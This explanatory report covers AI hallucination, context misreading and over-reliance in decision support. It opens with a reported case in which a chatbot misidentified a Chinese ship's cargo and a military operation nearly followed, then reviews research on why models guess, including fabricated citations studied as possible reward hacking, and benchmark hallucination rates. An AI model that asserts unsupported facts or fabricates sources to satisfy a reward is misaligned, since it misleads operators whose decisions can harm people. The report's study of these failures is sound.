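# Hallucination, misread context and over-trust in AI decision support

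## Where an AI-advised decision can go wrong

AI decision support is software that informs or recommends while a person still makes the formal decision. Doctors, lawyers, officials and intelligence analysts now use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for this work. The models can summarise records, answer questions about them and draft the document that goes to the decision-maker. Three failures recur. The first is hallucination, in which the model adds a plausible statement that is false or that its material does not support. The second is context misreading, in which the model misstates, leaves out or misapplies material it received. The third is over-reliance, in which the operator acts on the output with too little checking. The operator is the person who uses the output to decide or to advise a decision-maker.

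A single decision can involve hallucination, misread context and over-trust. A US intelligence report from spring 2026 about a Chinese ship is a good first case because press accounts follow it from an analyst's first question to aircraft in the air.

### The Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September 2026, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. During the war with Iran, an intelligence report that circulated in the US military claimed that a Chinese vessel then in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program.

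The claim started with intelligence from US Special Operations Command Pacific, based in Hawaii, about the ship's manifest, or cargo list. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about this intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, which retells CNN's account, the chatbot combined open-source intelligence (published material) with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other emissions) and produced the false finding about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. As Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* notes, military decision-makers are used to treating such reports as reliable.

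Plans to intercept the ship followed. Just before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the report more closely, learned that AI had helped to produce it, and found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation.

All of these details come from people CNN did not name, and some have more sources than others. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces the passage in which CNN counts its sources. Four described the plans to intercept, two said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and two, one of whom had also described the boarding party, said that planes were in the air. Ynetnews attributes all of these details to all four sources, which CNN's wording does not support. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The claim about war is that person's judgement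 of how China would have reacted, and nobody can test it.

CNN's account has no official confirmation. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had not responded when NDTV published the syndicated story *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China*. Three senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have since asked for inspectors general to investigate. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that they cited public reports, and that the material they released does not independently establish the failures. The many articles about the ship also trace back to CNN, so their number is little reason for more confidence.

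CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying. It is also unclear whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government one, although that may matter less than it seems, because a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* adds that there is no public information on which checks the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation, or on whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the late check was a standing safeguard or luck.

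### What the chatbot was doing

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Given "The ship's cargo consists of", the function might assign a fairly high probability to "steel", a lower one to "machine" and almost none to "yesterday". The software picks one token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text, and runs the function again on the longer text. A page of prose takes several hundred such rounds. Models that "reason" before they answer work the same way; they first generate working text and then continue from it.

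If *c* is the text the model starts from and *x₁, x₂, … xₙ* are the tokens it adds, the probability of the whole answer is

p(x₁ … xₙ | c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × p(xₙ | c, x₁ … xₙ₋₁).

No term in this product measures whether the answer is true. Training favours truth only indirectly. Developers adjust the function's parameters, which are its internal numbers, until it predicts a huge body of existing text well, and then adjust them further towards answers that people or automatic checks have rated highly. Since much of that text is accurate and raters tend to prefer accurate answers, true continuations are often the likely ones, but the model can hallucinate when a false continuation is more likely than a true one. An early mistake can also spread, because the model conditions every later token on the text so far, including any wrong token, and the rest of the paragraph may fit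 the error perfectly.

The starting text *c* is the context, which holds everything the model receives for the task, such as the operator's instructions, any documents, and the conversation so far. The model draws on this context, which is new each time, and on its parameters, which hold patterns from training and stay fixed afterwards. A ship's secret manifest is almost certainly absent from the training text, so a model can report its contents only if a person or program puts them into the context.

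Retrieval is the usual way of doing that automatically. A search program compares the question with a collection of documents, ranks the passages that seem to match, and copies the best ones into the context, which the model then uses to generate its answer. In many current systems the model writes the search queries itself and may run several searches before it answers. Retrieval supplies facts that are too recent, obscure or secret to be in the training data, and it gives the operator something to compare the answer with. The model still generates text in the same way, so a sentence in the answer may come from a retrieved passage, from patterns in the parameters, or from a mix of the two, and the reader can't tell which from the sentence alone.

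Older kinds of decision support are much simpler. A fixed alarm, such as a smoke detector, compares a measurement with a threshold and either sounds or stays silent. A classifier assigns each input one of a few labels, such as "suspicious" or "clear" for a breast scan. Both have only a few possible outputs, so a tester who knows the true answers can count the false alarms and misses. The operator also knows in advance what the system can be wrong about.

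Psychologists did much of the early work on automation bias, the tendency to let automated output replace one's own search for evidence, with alerts and similar aids. Their findings need some care when applied to language models, whose output is different. It is open-ended, so an intelligence summary might contain twenty separate factual claims, any of which could be wrong. If each has a 98% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole summary is right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67% (real errors tend to cluster, so this is only an illustration). Running the same question twice may also give two different answers. And while an alarm prompts the operator to look for evidence, a chatbot's answer usually comes with evidence and well-written reasons, whether or not the reasons are sound.

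### From source data to action

An AI-advised decision passes through six stages: source data, context, output, document, decision-maker and action. Errors can enter at nearly every stage, and some have nothing to do with the model.

Source data can be wrong or out of date before a system uses it. The senators' letter mentions a second reported case, in which an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data during an American strike in Minab, Iran. If that report is accurate, the platform could have processed its map correctly and still identified the wrong target. That would be an error in the data rather than a hallucination or a misreading of context, and a better model would not fix it.

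The next step that can go wrong is choosing what goes into the chatbot's context. Accounts of the ship case differ on how this happened. Hindustan Times reports that the chatbot combined the signals intelligence with open sources, which sounds like retrieval from government databases. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that the analyst fed in the mixture. If the analyst chose the material, he or she had presumably seen it and could have noticed that the answer did not match. If a search program chose it, the analyst may never have looked at the intercepts behind the finding.

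Hallucinations and misread context both appear in the AI's output, which then becomes a document. In the ship case, this step deserves more attention than it tends to get. Formatting a finding adds no evidence to it, but can hide that it came from a chatbot. A reply in a chat window is recognizable as a chatbot's, whereas The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes the finished report as "formatted like any other". Rewriting the output can also remove a "possibly" or a "may", although there is no public evidence that the chatbot's first answer contained one.

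The analyst and the commanders then both relied too heavily on the chatbot, but in different ways. The analyst knew that the finding came from a chatbot and was best placed to check it against the manifest. The commanders had a standard report from a colleague. Officials discovered the use of AI only when they investigated the report, so the commanders probably trusted the analyst and the format without knowing that they were also trusting a chatbot. Telling them to be sceptical of AI would not have helped much, because they would first have needed to know that it had been used.

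Some of the officials who spoke to CNN partly blamed working conditions. Ynetnews reports their view that the technology increases the pressure on analysts to produce quickly, that younger analysts may trust it more readily, and that no single set of rules defines how to verify AI-generated information before it is used in operational decisions. "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster," one source said. These are insiders' impressions, and nobody has quantified them.

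### Invented or misread?

Much of the coverage calls the ship error a hallucination. The Maritime Executive wrote that the chatbot "made up a conclusion", and TechRadar that it "invented" the cargo details. The senators wrote of "potential AI-hallucination". CNN, in the passage that Slashdot reproduces, wrote more cautiously that the chatbot "inaccurately identified the material". CNN's wording is better because several quite different errors would fit the public facts.

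The model may have added nuclear components that nothing in the records pointed to, which would be hallucination in the strict sense. Or it may have misread context in one of two ways. The manifest may have listed something with both civilian and nuclear uses, as many pumps, valves and alloys have, and the model stated the nuclear use as fact. Or a search may have returned an intercept about another vessel, which the model then attached to this one. The underlying intelligence may even have been misleading and the chatbot repeated the mistake, although CNN's sources attributed the error to the chatbot's identification of the cargo.

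To tell whether the chatbot invented the cargo or misread the manifest, an investigator would need the original reporting on the manifest, the analyst's question, any passages a search had supplied, and the chatbot's first answer. Comparing the report with the manifest would quickly expose an invented cargo but might miss a misreading, because the item would be on the list, as the report claimed, and the checker would need to know what it is for.

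### Four outcomes of advice

Advice is right or wrong, and the operator follows it or rejects it. That gives four outcomes.

| | Operator follows the advice | Operator rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Good decision with the system's help | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | The operator stops the error |

Under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, or checking advice more than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, or checking advice less than they warrant. Both definitions include checking because outcomes depend partly on luck. An operator who forwards a hundred chatbot answers without reading them has over-relied on the chatbot even if every answer is correct.

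Skepticism helps only if the operator is more likely to reject wrong advice than right advice, which requires some evidence beyond the advice itself. Suppose 90 of 100 recommendations are right. An operator who accepts them all follows 10 wrong ones. An operator who rejects one in five at random follows 8 wrong ones on average, but also rejects 18 right ones. In most settings, avoiding two errors does not justify losing 18 correct recommendations.

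The amount of checking needed depends on the stakes. Let *e* be the chance that the advice is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would catch the error, *H* the harm from following wrong advice and *C* the burden of the check, including delay. The check is worth making when *e* × *d* × *H* is greater than *C*. A fuller version would also subtract the harm done when a check leads someone to reject good advice. For a chatbot's suggested wording in an email, *H* is tiny and a glance is enough. For an armed boarding of a Chinese ship, *H* is enormous, so it is worth going back to the manifest before the aircraft takes off, even if the system is very reliable.

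The ship case fits two cells of the table, depending on which link in the decision chain one scores. The analyst followed wrong advice, and so did the commanders while planning the interception, but officials rejected the advice at the last link. Someone who scores only final actions would record a success for human review and miss the two earlier failures.

The case also does not show how often such errors happen. One of CNN's sources said it was not an isolated case. But TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million Defense Department personnel had used GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform, and had entered tens of millions of prompts within five months. It is not known whether the analyst was using that platform. With so much use, a few known errors could come from a system that is nearly always right or from one whose errors mostly go unnoticed.

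## Hallucination: what it is and why language models do it

A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a language model adds to the material it received. For example, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what the abbreviation PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none said it didn't know or asked for more context.

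The word "plausible" excludes gibberish, which current models rarely produce. "Unsupported" also covers statements that happen to be true. A model that has no information about someone's birthday and outputs "10 September" will be right for about one person in 365. A test would mark such a lucky guess correct, but an operator has no more reason to rely on it than on any other date.

### Errors, lies and misreadings

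Suppose a chatbot summarises a hospital record for a doctor, and the summary lists a penicillin allergy. If the record doesn't mention allergies, the model has hallucinated. If the record rules out a penicillin allergy, the model has misread its context. If the record wrongly lists the allergy, the summary is faithful but false, and the error comes from the source data. Spelling mistakes, arithmetic slips and poor advice are also errors, but mostly not hallucinations. A popular myth repeated from the training text is a borderline case because the model did not invent it, but it still counts as a hallucination here if it is false and nothing in the context supports it.

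A speaker lies only if they believe the statement is false and mean to deceive. Hallucination is defined only by the output and the material behind it, so a hallucination alone is not evidence of that belief or intention. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) measured how often models make up references and explicitly did not claim that the models were deceiving anyone.

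Researchers often use "hallucination" more broadly than this report does. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses a common division into "intrinsic" hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, and "extrinsic" ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. Its intrinsic example is a question about how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials, although the word was in the prompt. In this report's terms, most intrinsic hallucinations are context misreadings. A published "hallucination rate" may therefore cover both hallucinations and context misreadings, which matters when comparing figures. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026), for instance, applies the word to false, unsupported and context-unfaithful output alike.

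### How true training text can produce false statements

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict existing text. The result is called a base model. Post-training then adjusts it to give more useful answers. The best-developed theory of hallucination, by Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang, has a separate explanation for each stage. They published it as a preprint in September 2025 and published a revised version in Nature in April 2026.

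In the pretraining half of the argument, Kalai and colleagues set out to prove that a model which fits its training text well will make some errors even if that text contains none. The claim doesn't cover every model. One that always outputs "I don't know" is never wrong, and neither is one that copies its training documents word for word, but both fit language in general badly.

Their proof links generating statements to marking them. Imagine a pile of plausible statements. Half come from the training text, so they are valid, and half are random picks from all the plausible false ones. The task, which they call "Is-It-Valid", is to label each statement as valid or as an error. Any language model can serve as the marker, because it assigns a probability to every text. The procedure labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a cut-off, and an error otherwise. The bound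 is then

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where

- err is the probability that a statement generated by the model is an error;
- err_iiv is the share of the pile that the procedure labels wrongly;
- |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible false ones (the cut-off is 1/|E|);
- δ is the gap between two totals, the probability that the model gives to all statements above the cut-off and the share of the training text that those statements make up.

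The factor of 2 appears when we look at the two ways to mark a statement wrongly. If a false statement is above the cut-off, the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, which is over twice its weight in the pile. If a true statement is below the cut-off, the model gives it very little probability. When δ is small, the model's total probability below the cut-off has to match that of the training text, so any probability missing from the true statements there goes to false ones.

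δ tends to be small after pretraining. If it were large, scaling the above-cut-off probabilities up or down would improve the fit to the training text, and improving that fit is all that pretraining does. Kalai and colleagues call this a weak form of calibration. It is much weaker than a match between stated confidence and accuracy.

The bound can be illustrated with a model that always names a date when asked for a birthday that never appears in its training text. There is one true date and there are 364 false ones. Without any information about the birthday, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the procedure labels every date an error. It misclassifies only the true date, which makes up half the examples being classified, so err_iiv is 1/2. With δ at zero, the bound is 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365,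 also 99.7%.

A real model has seen some birthdays. To estimate how many it has not seen, Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is roughly 20%. Similarly, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text is an estimate of how often questions will concern facts that never appear. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. The full theorem subtracts some corrections, the largest of which is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. This is about 0.12 for a million examples, which cancels more than half of the 20%, and about 0.015 for a hundred million.

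OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares this to labelling pet photographs. With enough labelled photographs, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no amount of training will let it work out a pet's birthday from a photograph, because there is no pattern to learn. Similarly, a language model can learn spelling from patterns in text, but it can't work out one-off facts that way.

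The theorem describes a simplified world in which facts are random, independent of each other and always written in the same way. It explains why models rarely get a country's capital wrong (capitals appear over and over, so the bound is close to zero) and often get obscure dates wrong. It is less able to explain made-up references to books and papers, which are among the best-known hallucinations. Authors and publishers mention a publication in many places, so few should appear only once. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a different cause, that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. They explain the miscounted Ds in a similar way. The model receives DEEPSEEK as the chunks D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes the letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its working before answering, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

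### Why guessing survives later training

Post-training could in principle correct this by teaching the model to output "I don't know" wherever the base model would have made something up. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks, the standard question sets that developers use to compare models, discourage this. Most give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess might earn the point, so it is always a better choice than "I don't know". Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may earn 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer with some hallucinations may earn 5 or 6.

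Their remedy is to take points off for errors. Choose a confidence threshold *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If an answer has a probability *c* of being right, its expected score is

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *c* is greater than *t*. Answering therefore pays only above the threshold. A model that is 20% sure gains 0.2 points on average by guessing under plain accuracy scoring, where *t* is 0. At *t* = 0.75 an error costs 3 points (the preprint misprints this as 2), and the same guess loses 2.2 points on average.

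| Chance that the answer is right | *t* = 0 (error costs 0) | *t* = 0.5 (costs 1) | *t* = 0.75 (costs 3) | *t* = 0.9 (costs 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The right threshold depends on the use. A wrong guess about what an abbreviation stands for usually does little harm, but one about how many people a lift can carry may kill someone.

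OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, was right on 24% of them, wrong on 75%, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26%, and abstained on 52%. o4-mini ranks slightly higher on accuracy, but when it gave an answer it was right only about a quarter of the time, against 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. If a right answer earned 1 point, an error lost 1 point, and an abstention scored 0, o4-mini would average −0.51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini −0.04.

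The comparison illustrates the incentive, but it also counts a little against the strong version of the theory. OpenAI released the more cautious model even though it scored lower on accuracy, so developers evidently can put other goals ahead of benchmark scores. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is the best strategy under benchmark scoring, and they point out that developers use benchmark scores to choose data, designs and finished models. That is a reasonable argument that the scoring causes the guessing, but they have not shown it by experiment. The direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models under different scoring rules. Three of the four researchers also work or have worked at OpenAI, which can decide how to reward its own models in training regardless of how public leaderboards score them.

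### Stating the penalty in the question

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, used in some school examinations. Kalai and colleagues propose also stating the scoring in the question itself, which they call an "open rubric". For example, the prompt might end by saying that a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so it is best to abstain below 50% confidence. They want developers to put such instructions into the main benchmarks, because separate hallucination tests rarely influence which model looks best.

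Four leading models were tested on SimpleQA in February 2026, with and without a simple safeguard. With the safeguard, the model answers each question twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't.

| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated: without → with safeguard | Average score, penalty of 1 stated: without → with safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
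| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

So a developer would reject the safeguard if they looked only at accuracy but adopt it if they used the open rubric. A hidden penalty would also have favoured the safeguard, but stating the penalty lets the model respond to it. With a penalty of 1 and no safeguard, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 when the prompt did not mention the penalty to 0.18 when it did, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22.

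The models adjusted far too little to higher penalties. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so a program that abstained on every question would have scored higher. An operator who writes "only answer if you are certain" into a prompt can expect some effect, but not enough to rely on.

A second run, with GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, shows that one instruction can greatly change how often a model abstains. When the prompt didn't mention scoring, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and gave no answer to the rest. When the prompt said that errors carried no penalty and asked for a best guess, it answered 21.8% correctly and 76.7% incorrectly. Its parameters, and so whatever knowledge they hold, were the same in both conditions. It stopped abstaining on about 62% of the questions, but its accuracy rose by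 only about 6 percentage points, so most of those abstentions had avoided wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues concede that the proposal has a practical weakness, because users rarely state a confidence threshold. A commander or doctor who asks a chatbot a question will not usually add that a wrong answer loses nine points. Unless someone builds the threshold into the system, a model that behaves well under open rubrics may not do so in ordinary use.

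### Models with search

The bound holds for any model, including the many chatbots that can now look things up, but it guarantees a substantial error rate only when err_iiv is large and δ is small. If a search puts the ship's manifest into the context, the model no longer has to have memorised an arbitrary fact about the cargo. It can tell true statements about the cargo from false ones much more easily, so err_iiv falls. Post-training may also raise δ, which weakens the bound further. The 20% birthday result is therefore not an estimate of how often a finished chatbot with search will be wrong.

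The argument about scoring carries over much better, because a model whose search finds nothing useful can still guess or abstain, and accuracy-only scoring still favours the guess. Search also does little for miscounted letters and other errors about material already in the prompt. In decision support, the risk therefore arises when a search returns nothing or something close to the right document, because the answer may read just like a well-supported one.

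### Is hallucination inevitable?

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) claims to prove mathematically that hallucination is inevitable. One argument starts with a list of all models and a list of all possible questions. The correct answer to question 1 is defined as something other than model 1's output, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's output, and so on. Every model then gets at least one question wrong. Another argument uses the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can answer this for all programs, so any model that has to output yes or no will sometimes be wrong.

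Neither argument allows for abstaining. In the first, any output other than the defined answer counts as a hallucination, including "I don't know". In the second, the model can output only yes or no. A refusal would reveal "incompleteness", as Mohsin and colleagues write, but it would not be a false answer. Kalai and colleagues give the counterexample of a program that never hallucinates because it answers only what it can from a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, meaning models that closely fit the distribution of their training text.

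Such a program would have little commercial value. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs by other theorists that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. A model can therefore avoid hallucinating if it leaves some questions unanswered, and how many depends on how well it separates the questions it can answer from those it can't. Even a small model can sometimes do this. OpenAI points out that a small model with no knowledge of Māori can abstain on a question in Māori, while a model that knows a little has to estimate whether it knows enough to answer.

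### Missing knowledge, or a failure to use it?

Three studies from 2026 suggest that missing knowledge explains at most part of hallucination, and that more training data and better search would therefore not be enough to cure it.

Hu and colleagues tested whether models go wrong even when they have the relevant facts. In one set of 2,925 questions, the model reads a short biography that fits two similar scientists, then a fact that rules one out, and must pick the right one. Across eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models without web access, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% in the main setting. Many errors remained even when the same model answered separate questions about the relevant facts correctly. A second set had 500 everyday problems, each with one tempting option that broke a practical constraint in the prompt. Gemini got 3.6% wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2%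 and DeepSeek 36.4%.

Hu and colleagues explain the errors by frequency: an association that is common in the training text overrides the decisive detail. But their mathematical model assumes that the prompt does not shift the balance between the two candidate answers, which comes close to assuming that the model ignores that detail. Their experiments are better evidence than their theorem. The questions were designed as traps, however, so the error rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. Because the decisive detail is often in the prompt, many of these errors are closer to misreading context than to inventing information. Models also had to choose one of two options, so the study can't show whether they would have abstained if allowed.

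Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the choice between answering and abstaining in ten open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used three sets of questions, some answerable and some not. One set is about things nobody knows, another pairs questions with a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and the third removes a document the model would need, much like a failed search. Just before the model produced its first word, the researchers compared its scores for the most likely word to begin an answer and the most likely word to begin an abstention. The difference correctly predicted whether the model answered or abstained 97.6% of the time.

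The models did carry information about which questions were unanswerable. In random pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the difference between the two scores was higher for the answerable one about 81% of the time. Yet for 27% of the unanswerable questions, the difference still favoured answering. Nguyen and colleagues then switched internal components of the models on and off to find which ones drive the choice between answering and abstaining. Typically, about 5% of the components had the most influence. Those that push towards answering tend to act in the earlier layers, while those that push towards abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision.

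Moderately strengthening the abstention components cut unsupported answers by about a third but raised needless abstentions from 32% to about 42%, so it only made the model more cautious overall. A small separate program that read the same components raised the share of correct decisions about whether to answer or abstain by 12.2 percentage points and cut needless abstentions to 13%. The models therefore contained usable information about their own limits that their output did not fully reflect. The study covers only unanswerable questions, and confident wrong answers to answerable ones may arise differently. The largest models in its follow-up tests had 35 billion parameters. The study also does not show why training produces this pattern, so its results are compatible with the incentive theory but do not confirm it.

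Naboulsi tested the incentive theory more directly, on fake citations. On this theory, raters tend to prefer answers that look well sourced, but checking sources is slow, so training may reward made-up references as much as real ones. Naboulsi registered the predictions in advance and put 900 questions on US federal case law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models, covering three model families at four stages each, from the base model to the finished release. A third of the questions concerned well-known works, a third concerned obscure but real ones, and a third had no correct citation. Each version answered every question under four prompts, for 43,200 answers.

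Asking post-trained models for at least two citations raised the share of their answers with at least one fabricated citation from 34% to 74%. Among base models the share fell from 9% to under 1%, but this is weaker evidence of honesty than it looks, since base models hardly cite anything and the share rose in a base model that Naboulsi added later. A prompt that asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources raised the post-trained models' share only to about 45%, so most of the increase comes from the request for citations. Naboulsi reports the difference between the two prompts as 28 points, or 13 under the stricter preregistered procedure.

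Missing knowledge alone can't explain this, because the models' knowledge was the same under every prompt. To isolate the effect of incentives, Naboulsi predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most for obscure works. A model is unlikely to remember either an obscure citation or one that doesn't exist. The prediction failed in both the original twelve models and a larger set of fifteen. Most of the rise also appeared after the first step of post-training, in which models imitate example answers and receive no ratings. The models may have learned to follow instructions, including the instruction to cite, which would explain that timing at least as well. Naboulsi concludes that reward is a possible but unproven cause.

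For an operator, the trigger may matter more than the cause. Many legal, medical and intelligence documents require sources, and a template with a required source field is in effect a request for citations. Naboulsi's models had no search, so the rates will not transfer directly to systems that do. In the same experiment, telling the models that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation reduced the share of answers with any citation from 68% to 32%.

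## How often language models hallucinate in professional work

A language model's hallucination rate depends on how it is measured. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reported that 4.8% of responses from GPT-5's reasoning version contained at least one major factual error. Three months later, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reported a hallucination rate of 81% for GPT-5 at high effort.

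Both figures can be right. OpenAI took typical requests from ChatGPT users, let the model search the web, and counted the responses with a major error. Jackson and colleagues asked difficult factual questions without search. Their 81% also covers only the questions that GPT-5 did not answer correctly. The model gave a wrong answer to 81% of those and abstained or was only partly right on the rest.

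### A percentage of what?

Suppose two models each receive the same 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 45 |
| Wrong | 36 | 11 |
| Declined | 4 | 44 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 36% | 11% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 37.5% | 19.6% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 90% | 20% |

Model A gives more right answers than model B, but also over three times as many wrong ones. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *k* points, A scores 60 − 36*k* and B scores 45 − 11*k*, so B is better when *k* is above 0.6. In most of the settings this report covers, *k* is far higher than that.

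The last three rows are all legitimate hallucination rates, but they suit different purposes. The last row measures how a model behaves when it doesn't know the answer. An operator with an answer already on the screen needs the second-to-last row, which measures how often the model is wrong when it chooses to answer.

In April 2026, GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, and had a hallucination rate of 86%. That rate applies only to the 43% of questions the model did not answer correctly, so it gave about 37 wrong answers per 100 questions, or 0.65 for every correct one. Artificial Analysis also published a net score at the time, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. GPT-5.5's was 20, which confirms the count of wrong answers. Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark. It Also Hallucinates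 More Than Any Competitor* put the ratio at 1.51 false answers for every correct one because it divided 86 by 57, as if the hallucination rate applied to all the questions.

### Scores of current models

AA-Omniscience is the most useful public source for comparing current models because Artificial Analysis keeps testing new ones. The original set had 6,000 questions on business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a language model wrote them from authoritative sources. In October 2026 the company moved to version 1.1, which removed questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes the current test as 3,000 open questions, which each model answers once without search or other tools.

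The table below combines the published accuracy, hallucination rates and net scores. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the other two. The last column excludes partly right answers.

| Model and setting | Date and version | Right | Hallucination rate (share of misses) | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | Nov 2025, original | 39% | 81% | about 49% | about 56% |
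| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Nov 2025, original | 16% | 26% | about 22% | about 58% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | Apr 2026, original | 57% | 86% | about 37% | about 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | Nov 2026, v1.1 | 68% | about 69% | about 22% | about 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | Nov 2026, v1.1 | about 59% | 11% | about 5% | about 7% |

Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon are a real example of models A and B. Fable 5.1 ranks first on accuracy in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, but gave more than four times as many wrong answers as Carbon. Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48 at maximum effort, between Carbon's 54 and Fable's 46. Its accuracy was at most 66%, so it answered no more than about 18% of the questions wrong.

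However, many operators could not choose Carbon. Only selected users had access when it came out on 28 October 2026 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026).

The newest results, published on 17 November, are in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). At maximum effort, GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59% and GPT-6.2 Sol had a rate of 55%. Only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate than GPT-6.2 Astra. The gap between the two OpenAI models' hallucination rates could partly be chance, since a rate calculated from 1,000 misses has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

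It is less clear whether OpenAI's models are improving. On 3 September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra on the same questions, while accuracy rose by 4 points. The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from the newer set, which removed easy questions, so a fair comparison would need both models' results on the same version. Some of the rise may still be real, because removing easy questions mostly lowers accuracy and should affect the hallucination rate less.

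A low hallucination rate can also be misleading. Claude 4.5 Haiku's rate was 26% and GPT-5's was 81%, but the answers Haiku gave were wrong about as often as GPT-5's. Haiku gave fewer than half as many wrong answers, but it also gave far fewer correct ones. The lowest rate in early September 2026 was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that almost certainly achieved it by declining nearly every question it couldn't answer correctly.

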